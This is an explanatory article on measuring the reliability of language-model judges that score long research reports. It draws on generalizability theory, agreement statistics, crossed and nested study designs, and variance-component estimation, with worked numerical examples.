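# Measuring the reliability of model judges that grade long reports on several dimensions

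## What a model judge does and what it means for its scores to be reliable

A model judge is a language model prompted to score, rank or check another text. Developers use model judges mainly where no automatic test can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, such as for long research reports. "Deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and write up their findings with citations, produce such reports in minutes, but experts take far longer to grade them. Anyone who relies on a judge's scores instead needs to know how much of a score depends on the report itself and how much on the choice of judge, the wording of the prompt, random variation between runs and the order of the reports.

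Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a typical judge in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. Their program sends a research question and a complete report to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Reports from three of the four commercial systems they tested average between about 5,500 and 9,200 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), so a 6,000-word report falls within that range. The prompt contains four criteria, with a description of each level from 0 to 4, and a fifth question about whether the judge likes the report overall. GPT-4o replies with its reasons and five scores, for comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality.

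Under the prompt's rules, satisfactory work should score about 2, and scores above 3 or below 1 need substantial reasons. Yet every system averaged between 2.93 and 3.80 on every dimension. The reports may have been very good or GPT-4o may be lenient, and the five numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

The model is also only one part of the measuring instrument. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also includes the prompt, the decoding settings (which control how random the output is), the parser that extracts the verdict and the rule that combines verdicts. Their own experiment with debating judges shows why the parser matters. The code recorded any first-round verdict it could not read as a vote for option A, and they could not tell how often this happened because they had not saved the raw replies.

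### Judging formats

A judge can score one report by itself (pointwise judging), choose between two reports on the same question (pairwise) or put several in order (listwise). It can also score a report against a reference report, which falls between scoring a report alone and choosing between reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepResearch Bench, a test of research agents, does this. The judge scores both the report and a high-quality reference, and the final score, out of 100, is the report's share of the two scores added together. A report that scores the same as the reference gets 50.

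*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines pointwise judging, which scores one report at a time, with pairwise judging, which compares two. It uses both because a single score does not show which contributions make one report more useful than another, and a preference does not show that either report did what the task required. The benchmark has 776 pointwise criteria, scored from 1 to 5, and 323 pairwise guidelines, with five levels from clearly worse to clearly better. Task coverage is judged entirely pointwise, while reasoning, synthesis and nearly all of readability are judged pairwise. In a market analysis, for instance, the judge can check whether a spending estimate states its assumptions by reading one report, but it is easier to decide whether a scenario model helps the reader more than a breakdown of consumer groups by reading both reports.

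Whether a model judge compares reports side by side or scores them singly can greatly affect its accuracy. Liu and colleagues had the same models judge reports side by side and then score them one at a time, using the scores to rank them. Side-by-side judging was more accurate by 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. Much of the gap comes from ties, which counted as mistakes and arose because the single scores clustered at 80 and 85. I would not expect so large a gap everywhere, because Liu and colleagues deliberately selected reports of similar length and quality, and the judges did not have the detailed rubrics used to determine the correct answers.

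Changing the scale does not clearly reduce the crowding. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) documents it on both 1–5 and 1–10 scales. On the 1–5 scale, one judge, InternLM2.5 20B, gave a strictly higher score to the response GPT-4 preferred in only 16.9% of cases. The prompt in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) allows any real number from 0 to 10, describes bands of the scale in words and includes a warning that scores above 9 should be rare.

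A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no items. The score is the total weight of the items the report satisfies, divided by the total weight of all items. Liu and colleagues give an example with four items weighted 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2; a report that misses only the third scores 0.75. The judge no longer has to decide whether a report deserves an 80 or an 85, but with only four items, one changed verdict moves the score by 20 to 30 points out of 100.

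Designers must also decide how many dimensions a judge should score in one call. Fan and colleagues ask for all five scores at once, whereas the *DeepResearchEval* prompt covers a single dimension and includes an instruction to avoid overlap with the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, go further and by default send each criterion separately because of the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the scores for separate dimensions. They reached the same broad conclusions about cost, accuracy and shared errors when their judges scored whole rubrics at once, but they tested the judges on essays, chat replies and dialogues, which are much shorter than research reports.

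### Why long reports are different

Most evidence about model judges comes from short texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average text length in seven earlier tests of judges ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. Texts in the paper's own test, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens, and the scientific surveys among them average nearly 29,000.

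At that length the judge has to assess the organisation of the whole, consistency between distant sections, and coverage and depth across many subtopics, all of which hardly arise in a short answer. Fan and colleagues found that judges reading a complete report often miss repetition, so they have the judge compare paragraphs two at a time. A report of 40 paragraphs contains 780 such pairs, and they limit the comparisons to 30. The OpenAI reports in their study contain on average 109 pairings of a claim with a cited source, so a single accuracy score for such a report has to summarise over a hundred separate checks.

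Long reports also have more room for material that looks relevant. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an external electric field when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered software syntax and general background, with a few sentences on orientation, the actual difficulty. The judge Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Length probably doesn't explain all of the error, since accuracy fell as outputs grew on only some of the six datasets. No set-up exceeded 0.67 accuracy overall.

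### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if a report would get the same score when graded again under equally acceptable conditions. They are valid if they measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with thermometers. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is reliable but inaccurate, while one that fluctuates at random cannot be usefully accurate. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

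Fan and colleagues may have found a consistent bias in their model judge, GPT-4o. Gemini's reports, the longest in their study, scored highest on clarity and second highest on comprehensiveness and insightfulness, but lowest on overall quality. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o penalises very long text, though the same reports also scored lowest on coherence, which could explain the low overall score instead. If GPT-4o does penalise length, the penalty would recur on every run, and repeating the grading would make the score look more trustworthy without correcting it.

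A second judge may not expose such an error either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language-model judges repeated the most confident mistakes of Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and no text, 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Agreement between judges is therefore evidence of reliability but rather weak evidence of validity.

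### Ranking and level

Some users need scores only to rank systems by the quality of their reports, while others need to know whether a report reaches a pass mark before they act on it. A judge that scores every report 20 points too high leaves the ranking unchanged but may pass reports that should fail. Measurement theorists therefore use two coefficients. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the share of score variance that is signal when scores are used only for ranking. The dependability coefficient, Φ, is the same share when the level of the scores matters, so it counts differences in severity between judges as error.

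Fan and colleagues compared their judge with experts on both level and ranking. Its quality scores differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on the 0–4 scale, and it ranked three reports in the same order as the experts 61.11% of the time.

Published studies mostly report one of a handful of agreement statistics, and they do not all respond to the same thing.

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding a constant to one set leaves it unchanged.
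- Cohen's kappa is the agreement two raters achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of identical labels and p_e the rate expected if each rater labelled at random with their usual frequencies. The quadratically weighted form penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 1 against a 5 costs sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.
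- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, for any number of raters and with scores missing. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from differences between the reports. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters, and its absolute-agreement version treats the gap as error.

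An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores. For one dataset in LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues report an average-measure ICC of 0.76 between two human annotators. By the usual formula for averaging raters, that corresponds to about 0.61 for a single annotator.

Reliability statistics can differ widely for the same set of scores. In an invented example, Judge A gives five reports 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 out of 100, and Judge B gives the same reports 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90.

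| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.24 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | −0.20 |

The two judges rank the reports in the same order, so the first two statistics are at their maximum. For absolute agreement, the variance between reports is 62.5 and the 20-point gap adds a variance of 200 between judges, which gives 62.5/262.5, or 0.24. For weighted kappa, the squared gap on each report is 400, against an average of 500 when A's and B's scores are paired at random, so kappa is 1 − 400/500, or 0.20. Absolute agreement and weighted kappa converge as the number of reports grows. Alpha is negative because two scores for the same report differ by more, on average, than two scores drawn at random from all ten. With a pass mark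 of 75, judge A fails all five reports and judge B passes four.

Rao and Callison-Burch report both weighted kappa and the judge's offset, which is its average score minus the human average. Correlation alone would make these judges look interchangeable. On six of their seven sets of graded-scale judgments, Jev and every language-model judge scored lower on average than the human raters.

### What essay scoring contributes

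Educational researchers found the same problems with human graders over a century ago. In studies from 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott showed that grades varied widely for written essays and for extended answers in geometry. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), Brennan attributes part of this variation to untrained raters and the lack of agreed rubrics.

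Later work named the errors raters make. Severity is a tendency to score consistently lower or higher than other raters. Halo, which Thorndike described in 1920, makes scores on separate dimensions more strongly correlated than they should be. Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale, and drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. Model judges show versions of all these errors, with some differences. Their scores cluster near the top of the scale more than in the middle. They do not tire, but a provider can replace the model. Yang and colleagues point out that if a score then changes, the change alone is not enough to tell whether the new judge is more capable or just biased differently.

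The other contribution is a theory of error. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus a single error term, X = T + E. One can estimate the size of E by grading everything twice and correlating the results, but the correlation does not show whether the error came from the rater, the task or the day. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam addressed this in 1972 with generalizability theory, which Brennan set out at length in a 2001 textbook. The theory uses analysis of variance to split E into named sources. It replaces the true score with the universe score, the average a person (or a report) would get over all the grading conditions one is willing to accept.

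Brennan's example is a Californian science assessment in which students did five tasks and three raters scored each one. Differences in raters' severity accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in single scores, while nearly half came from students doing relatively well on some tasks and badly on others. This breakdown makes it possible to compare designs, which E alone would not allow. Ten tasks with one rater would give an Eρ² of 0.82, against 0.73 for five tasks with three raters, and would need only ten ratings per student instead of fifteen.

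*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to twelve model judges of student essays and finds that differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variation. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Californian raters graded short science tasks rather than essays, and had training and a well-defined rubric. Still, the gap is too large to assume that the choice of a model judge matters as little as the choice of a trained human rater did in California.

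## Deciding what the scores must generalize over and laying out the study

A generalizability study can estimate only the sources of error that its designers varied. If one judge graded every report with one prompt, no later calculation can recover how the scores would have looked under another judge or another wording. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one". The effect of the missing facet is still in the data, but it is mixed up with other effects and biases the reliability figures. The designers therefore have to make most of the important decisions before they collect any scores.

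### Reports or systems

The object of measurement is whatever the user wants to tell apart using the scores, such as reports for an editor deciding whether to publish one. When a developer is choosing between research agents, the object is the agent, and each report is only a sample of what that agent can write.

If the object is the system, topics become a facet, meaning a condition that could acceptably have been different. Some topics are harder for every system. In *DEER* (2025), a test of research agents, scores were generally higher in AI, engineering and psychology than in history and physics. Such differences have little effect on a ranking as long as all the systems write on the same topics. But if one system is relatively good at history and another at physics, the ranking depends on which topics the researchers pick.

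In Brennan's Californian science assessment, this kind of error had a variance of 0.493, against 0.298 for differences between students. Averaging over five tasks cuts the 0.493 to 0.099, and adding raters does not reduce it further. Even with unlimited raters, Eρ² could not exceed 0.298/(0.298 + 0.099), or 0.75, and three raters already gave 0.73. Regrading the same reports does not reduce this error either, so it limits reliability in the same way.

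High agreement between graders can hide how much scores depend on the task. Suppose two raters grade every student on the same single task, and a researcher correlates their scores. Brennan points out that this correlation counts the student-by-task variance as signal, because the task never changes. With the Californian figures, the correlation would be about 0.84, but the generalizability of the same single score is about 0.32 if the task could have been a different one. Similarly, two model judges could agree closely about reports on one topic, and their scores could still be a poor guide to how the systems perform on other topics.

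More topics help with this error. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine AI agents on 80 scientific discovery problems from 20 domains. About 41% of the variance in single outcomes was specific to one agent on one problem, yet the agents' percentages of problems solved had a reliability of 0.94 for those domains and 0.90 for a new sample of domains. But more topics will not reduce every error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that the error from an interaction shrinks with the number of sampled levels of the facet involved, so if judges disagree about which system is better, the study needs more judges.

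A developer could also reduce topic error by choosing forty near-identical questions about battery chemistry, but the scores would then support claims about little besides battery reports. The theory doesn't specify how wide the domain should be, so Brennan leaves it to the investigator to define the domain and defend the chosen tasks as a reasonable sample of it.

Systems also write a different report each time they run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on the same software tasks and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers scientific tasks, about half of the score variance among genuine attempts came from rerunning the same configuration. Neither study measured long reports, so the size of the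 effect there is uncertain. With only one report per system per topic, we can't distinguish a system's weakness on a topic from an unlucky draft. Telling them apart requires a second report from the same system on the same topic, because running the judge again only means regrading the first.

### Which conditions to vary

The next step is to list the grading conditions that the user would accept as readily as the ones used. Measurement theorists call this set the universe of admissible observations. If the user would be equally happy with scores from any of six models, the universe includes all six. It excludes models from outside providers if company policy forbids sending reports to them.

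Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, names three facets that usually matter for model judges: the wording of the prompt, the model, and the run (an independent repeat of the same call). The tutorial uses simulated ratings of short written requests, so its numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges.

Order is a further facet. The order of criteria can affect scores only if a judge scores several in one call, and the order of reports only if it compares them. A pair of reports has only two orders, so it makes more sense to use both than to sample one. An earlier version of the *JudgeSense* benchmark (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. The benchmark now presents each pair in both orders, which gives such a judge a score of 50%. Four reports have 24 possible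 orders, so sampling is the only practical choice.

Dimensions are normally fixed. The rubric's writers chose accuracy, coverage and reasoning because they wanted to know about those particular qualities, and they would not accept a score for style in place of one for accuracy. Treating dimensions as a random sample from a larger set would count the difference between a report's high accuracy and low clarity as measurement error. It is better to analyse each dimension separately, or to use the multivariate form of the theory, which also estimates how the dimensions vary together. Brennan observes that most studies also treat the rubric as fixed, since they use only one, and that readers then need to know the rubric to interpret the scores.

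Checklist items are less clear-cut. A list of thirty facts that a good report should mention is one of many that experts could have drawn up, so a researcher who wants to generalize beyond it should treat the items as a sample.

### What counts as the same prompt

Two wordings belong to the same facet only if they require the same judgement. By Kishore's rule, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. A correct report with poor citations would get different scores under "Rate the report's factual accuracy" and "Rate the report's factual accuracy and the quality of its sources", but that difference would not measure the judge's sensitivity to wording. The opposite error is to count a changed comma as a new wording, which makes the judge look more stable than it is.

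Kishore recommends settling the rubric first, then varying features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the score descriptions, the role given to the judge ("you are an experienced reviewer") and the output format. Two experts should confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection begins.

Researchers disagree about whether prompt wordings may differ in output format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all wordings to keep the same answer format, rubric, inserted content, reasoning level and scoring mode. In the paper's multiple-choice test, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until they were cut off. After Messing excluded that prompt, the remaining differences in wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score.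 Counting the cut-off replies as wrong answers would have raised the figure to 70%. Changing the output from a plain number to a structured record is probably harmless if the parser reads both equally well, but a small pilot should check this first. Asking for reasons before the score is a bigger change and should be treated as a separate factor.

Bellibatlu and colleagues turned part of the equivalence check into a program. It tests whether two wordings

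- allow the same set of answers;
- attach the same meaning to each answer;
- use vocabulary from the same task;
- differ by more than a trivial edit.

The second test addresses another fault in their earlier version. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "NO" meant accurate, while the others used "YES" for accurate. The earlier version therefore counted judges as inconsistent when they answered both correctly. The fault was discovered because the apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly identical for every judge, which pointed to the template rather than the models.

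This kind of program can catch a reversed answer but not a subtle shift in standard. "Factually correct" and "accurate" may set slightly different standards, and paired templates in the benchmark differed by as much as 3.7 school grades in reading difficulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent person or model checked their forty pairs of instructions for this release. The expert check is therefore the only safeguard against subtle changes in meaning, and it takes an afternoon for four to ten wordings.

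### Crossed and nested layouts

Two facets are crossed if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. One is nested in the other if each level of the second has its own separate set of levels of the first. With six judges, A to F, and three reports, the two layouts look like this.

| Layout | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges crossed with reports | A, B | A, B | A, B |
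| Judges nested within reports | A, B | C, D | E, F |

In the crossed layout, if judge A scores all three reports lower than judge B does, A is evidently stricter. In the nested layout, a low score for report 2 could mean a weak report or strict judges, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Nesting combines the variance from judges' severity with the variance from judges ranking reports differently: σ²(j:p) = σ²(j) + σ²(pj), where p stands for reports and j for judges. Differences in severity then affect the ranking of the reports as well as the level of their scores.

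Testing programmes for people often have to use nested designs. NCME gives the example of a TOEFL English test study in which different raters scored each combination of examinee and writing task. Model judges can all read the same report, so cost is the only reason not to cross them. NCME generally advises crossing everything in the study that estimates the variance components, because a researcher can work out the consequences of a nested design from crossed data but cannot recover the separate components from nested data.

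Some nesting is unavoidable. Runs are nested within each combination of report, judge and wording, because the first run of judge A does not correspond to the first run of judge B. Other nesting can go unnoticed. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item only one of ten possible pairs of templates. This was enough to measure how much rewording matters, but because different items got different templates, they could not conclude, and do not claim, that any template was more stable than another.

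### Random or fixed judges

A facet is random if its levels stand in for a larger set and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. This choice changes the reliability coefficients even though the scores stay the same. In Kishore's simulated example, four wordings and three models give an Eρ² of 0.93 if the models are treated as random and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed, while Φ rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The coefficients rise because the models' disagreement about particular responses no longer counts as error once the quantity being measured is defined as the average of these three models' scores.

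The higher figure is valid for a narrower claim. A developer who treats the judges as fixed can conclude that these four models, taken together, rate system A above system B. To conclude that competent judges in general would do so, the developer has to treat the judges as random and accept the lower figure. The narrower claim also goes out of date quickly, because once a provider withdraws one of the four models, nobody can grade a new report with the same set of judges.

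Messing treats judges as fixed, arguing that researchers select them deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) also fix their panel in *CyclicJudge*, taking the average of five judges as the target. They note that any bias common to all five becomes part of the target and is not counted as error. Messing's argument is sound for a laboratory that will keep using the same panel, but weaker for a published ranking, since most readers will take "system A writes better reports" as a claim about the reports and not about how four particular models scored them.

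Researchers who do want random judges should draw them from different vendors. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. They found that rewording had a practically meaningful effect on all four tasks when they treated the judges as independent, but they could establish this for only two tasks when they grouped the judges by vendor.

### Levels, settings and missing scores

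A variance estimated from three or four levels is very imprecise. In Kishore's simulated study, the estimated variance in severity among three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. For four wordings, the estimate is 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Wordings are easy to write, so Kishore recommends six to ten. Suitable models are scarcer, which is a practical reason to treat them as fixed, or at least to publish the interval. Separating run-to-run variation from everything else requires at least two runs.

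The temperature setting controls the randomness in a model's output. Chen and colleagues set it to 0 for every judge, which makes the comparison between models fair. A low temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't reduce differences between wordings or between judges. It can also hide uncertainty, because a model almost evenly split between a 3 and a 4 will give the same score nearly every time. The best setting for a reliability study is therefore the one the judge will run at in practice.

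How the model is accessed also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and through an agent harness, which is software that runs a model as an agent. This harness hid the temperature setting and sent items in batches of fifty. On a five-point coherence scale, the model's agreement with itself on identical prompts was 0.998 with direct calls and 0.684 through the harness.

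Some calls will produce no score. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges failed to label 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs, and smaller models tended to fail more often. Dropping these failures gives the more dependable models extra weight. Refusals are worse because they depend on the subject. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Claude judge that refused to score two of six safety questions whatever the answer was. The published average for that category was therefore based on four questions, which the original report did not mention. In JudgeSense, one judge declined about a quarter of the calls on a set of medical passages, while most of the others declined none. In a study of safety write-ups, scores are likely to be missing mainly for the reports on the most dangerous subjects.

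Bellibatlu and colleagues classify every call as a verdict, a refusal flagged by the provider, or a completed reply that the parser cannot read. They count unreadable replies as disagreement and leave refusals out. They then repeat the comparison between judges twice, first using only the items that every judge answered and then counting every refusal as disagreement. For numerical scores, a researcher could replace missing scores with the lowest possible score and then with the highest, and check whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

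When failed replies are rare and unrelated to the conditions under study, leaving them out has little effect on the results. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of replies failed for any judge, and that the share of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between original and altered inputs. Kishore deleted a random 3% of the simulated ratings and found that no variance component moved by more than 0.001, but this may not hold for refusals, which are not random.

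Providers update models without notice, so researchers should record the model version the provider reports, the date, the full prompt and the settings for each call. They should also keep the raw replies, because without them nobody can find a parsing error afterwards, as Yang and colleagues discovered with their debating judges. It also helps to finish the grading within a few days and send the calls in random order, so that an update halfway through does not affect only one system's reports.

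### A complete layout

Suppose a developer wants to compare three research systems. Each system writes one report on each of 40 topics, for 120 reports in total. Four judges, each from a different vendor, grade every report twice under each of four wordings of the grading prompt. Each wording lists the criteria in a different order, so the study will measure the combined effect of phrasing and order but can't separate the two.

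The study needs 120 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 3,840 calls, which give each report 32 scores on each dimension. Chen and colleagues commissioned research reports that average about 10,100 tokens, and at that length the judges would read roughly 39 million tokens. Scoring three dimensions in separate calls would take 11,520 calls and triple the reading. Pairwise judging would need 7,680 calls, each containing two reports, because three systems form three pairs per topic and each pair appears in both orders.

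This layout lets the developer separate the effects of topics, judges, wordings and runs, and check whether a judge favours one system. However, three systems are too few to estimate how much systems in general vary, so the developer should report the differences between them with standard errors and not rely on a reliability coefficient for systems. Also, with only one report per system per topic, the developer can't distinguish real weaknesses from unlucky drafts. Having each system write a second report on ten of the topics would separate the two, but would require 30 more reports and 960 more calls.

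Cheaper versions give up more.

| Layout | Calls | What the data can no longer separate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything crossed, two runs | 3,840 | Unlucky drafts from weakness on a topic |
| Everything crossed, one run | 1,920 | Also run-to-run variation from judges reacting differently to a wording on a particular report |
| One judge per topic, four wordings, two runs | 960 | Also a judge's view of a particular report from the report's quality |
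| One judge, one wording and one run per topic | 120 | Nearly all the sources of grading error from one another |

The versions with one judge per topic follow the round-robin scheme of Zhu and colleagues. The developer shuffles the topics and deals them out to the judges in turn, so that each judge grades all three systems on ten topics. Without shuffling, one judge might receive all the history topics if the list is sorted by subject. Since every judge grades each system equally often, differences in average severity cancel out of the systems' mean scores. A single report may still fall below a pass mark only because it went to the strictest judge. If judges disagree about which reports are good, that disagreement also stays in the scores, and the developer cannot measure it.

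Zhu and colleagues tested the scheme on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, with five judge calls per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resamples when a single judge did all the grading, in 27% when all five judges graded one answer, and in 20% under the round robin. The round robin did better than five judges on one answer because each judge graded a fresh answer, but the budget included only judge calls, not the cost of generating those answers. The gain is likely to be smaller for long reports, because a fresh research report costs more to generate than a fresh chat answer.

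Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot, and the two approaches work well together. The developer could cross everything on 12 topics, using 1,152 calls, then divide the other 28 topics among the judges, seven each, with one call per report, using 84 more. The total of 1,236 calls is less than a third of the full design. The estimates of grading error would then come from 36 reports instead of 120, and they would apply to the other 84 only if the 12 pilot topics were drawn at random from the 40.

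## Estimating the sources of variance and choosing how many judges, prompts and runs

A crossed study produces a table of scores with one row per call. The researcher uses it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the reports and how much from the judges, wordings and runs. A team can then use these estimates to predict how reliable other combinations of judges, wordings and runs would be, and compare grading schemes before paying for one.

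### The score model

Suppose every judge grades every report under every wording of the prompt, several times over. Generalizability theory writes each score as an overall average plus eight adjustments:

X_pqjr = μ + ν_p + ν_q + ν_j + ν_pq + ν_pj + ν_qj + ν_pqj + ν_r:pqj

Here p is the report, q the wording, j the judge and r the run. The colon means that runs are nested inside each combination of report, wording and judge. The last column below breaks down an invented score of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

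| Term | Meaning | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average over all reports, wordings and judges | 2.7 |
| ν_p | How far this report's universe score lies from that average | +0.8 |
| ν_q | How lenient this wording is across all reports and judges | −0.1 |
| ν_j | How lenient this judge is across all reports and wordings | +0.3 |
| ν_pq | How much this wording favours this report in particular | +0.1 |
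| ν_pj | How much this judge favours this report in particular | −0.4 |
| ν_qj | How much more lenient this judge is under this wording | 0.0 |
| ν_pqj | What recurs whenever this judge reads this report under this wording, beyond the terms above | +0.2 |
| ν_r:pqj | What is peculiar to this run, plus anything the study left out | +0.4 |

The report's universe score is 2.7 + 0.8, or 3.5, so this score is half a point too high. A single score isn't enough to work out the adjustments, but a large set of scores shows how big each kind tends to be. The variance of each kind of adjustment is called its variance component, written σ²(p), σ²(q) and so on. The model treats the adjustments as uncorrelated, so the eight components add up to the total variance of single scores.

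Each variance component is an average over all the reports, so it may describe some of them badly. For example, the model has one figure for run-to-run variation, but in a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, this variation was 0.001 for answers giving specialised advice and 0.033 for answers about sex crimes.

### Error variances, coefficients and the standard error

A grading scheme with n_q wordings, n_j judges and n_r runs gives each report the average of its scores. Averaging divides each component by the number of levels it is averaged over. If scores are used only for ranking, the error consists of the four components that affect some reports more than others:

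σ²(δ) = σ²(pq)/n_q + σ²(pj)/n_j + σ²(pqj)/(n_q·n_j) + σ²(r:pqj)/(n_q·n_j·n_r)

This is the relative error variance. It leaves out differences in severity, which do not affect the ranking. The absolute error variance, needed for a pass mark, adds them:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/n_q + σ²(j)/n_j + σ²(qj)/(n_q·n_j)

The two coefficients compare the variance between reports with each kind of error:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

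Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)]

The standard error of one report's score is the square root of σ²(Δ), in points on the grading scale. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) treats a score plus or minus one standard error as a 68% interval for the universe score. This interval requires normally distributed errors, although the score model doesn't. The standard error of the difference between two reports' scores, when both are graded under the same conditions, is √(2σ²(δ)), because severity cancels out.

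Researchers should report the standard error as well as the coefficients. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, warns that coefficients almost always need to be accompanied by information about error variances. An editor who knows only that Φ is 0.90 cannot tell whether a score might be wrong by a tenth of a point or by a whole point.

### Estimating the components

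The older estimation method is analysis of variance. It can be done by hand on a small invented example in which three judges each grade three reports once, using the same prompt wording.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Report B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Report C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The method starts from mean squares, which measure how widely a set of averages is spread. The report averages differ from the overall average of 3 by −1, 0 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Multiplying by the number of judges, 3, and dividing by one less than the number of reports, 2, gives a mean square of 3. The judges' averages have the same spread, so their mean square is also 3. After subtracting the effects of report and judge from each cell, four of the nine cells are off by one point. Their squares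 add up to 4, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a residual mean square of 1.

Even if all the reports were equally good, their averages would differ a little because of the residual variation. The expected mean square for reports is therefore σ²(pj) + 3σ²(p), where σ²(pj) includes run-to-run noise. Setting this equal to the observed value of 3, with σ²(pj) estimated as 1, gives σ²(p) = (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. The same calculation gives a variance of 0.67 for the judges' severity. With one judge, Eρ² would be 0.67/1.67, or 0.40, and Φ would be 0.67/2.33, or 0.29.

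The full design needs the same kind of subtraction. The component for judges favouring particular reports, for instance, is

σ²(pj) = [MS(pj) − MS(pqj)] / (n_q·n_r)

where MS stands for a mean square. In Kishore's simulated data, which have four wordings and five runs, the published components imply mean squares of 3.548 and 0.468. The difference, divided by 20, is 0.154.

Most researchers now fit a mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which looks for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the fact that the average is itself an estimate. With lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, this takes one command:

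```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|report) + (1|prompt) + (1|judge)
     + (1|report:prompt) + (1|report:judge) + (1|prompt:judge)
     + (1|report:prompt:judge), data = scores, REML = TRUE)
```

A term such as `(1|report)` gives each report its own adjustment, and the model estimates how much those adjustments vary. The residual is the run component. Replacing `(1|judge)` with `judge` treats the judges as fixed and estimates each judge's severity separately. REML and analysis of variance agreed to three decimals on Kishore's complete data. REML also handles missing scores, which complicate the hand calculation.

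### Negative estimates and very wide intervals

Subtracting mean squares can produce a negative variance estimate. If the three judges in the small example had the same average, their mean square would be 0 and the estimate would be (0 − 1)/3, or −0.33. A true variance can't be negative, so such an estimate is too low by chance. NCME notes that researchers often set negative estimates to zero before a D-study, and that a larger sample may remove the problem. REML estimates in lme4 are never negative, and lme4 warns of a "singular fit" when one reaches zero. An estimate of zero from three judges is weak evidence that judges in general are equally strict.

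An estimate can also be far too low or too high without looking odd. Three judges provide only two independent differences in severity, so a 95% interval for the variance estimated from them runs from about 0.27 to about 39 times the estimate. This explains the wide interval Kishore found for judges' severity, from 0.020 to 4.136.

This uncertainty affects Φ much more than Eρ². With four wordings and three judges, Φ is 0.90 and the standard error is about 0.35 points. If the variance of the judges' severity were 4.136, Φ would fall to about 0.43 and the standard error would rise to 1.2 points. Eρ² would not change, because it does not include severity. The component that matters most for ranking, σ²(pj), has a narrow interval, 0.126 to 0.191, because its estimate uses 120 responses for each judge. But this interval is valid only if judges outside the study disagree about particular responses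 as much as these three do.

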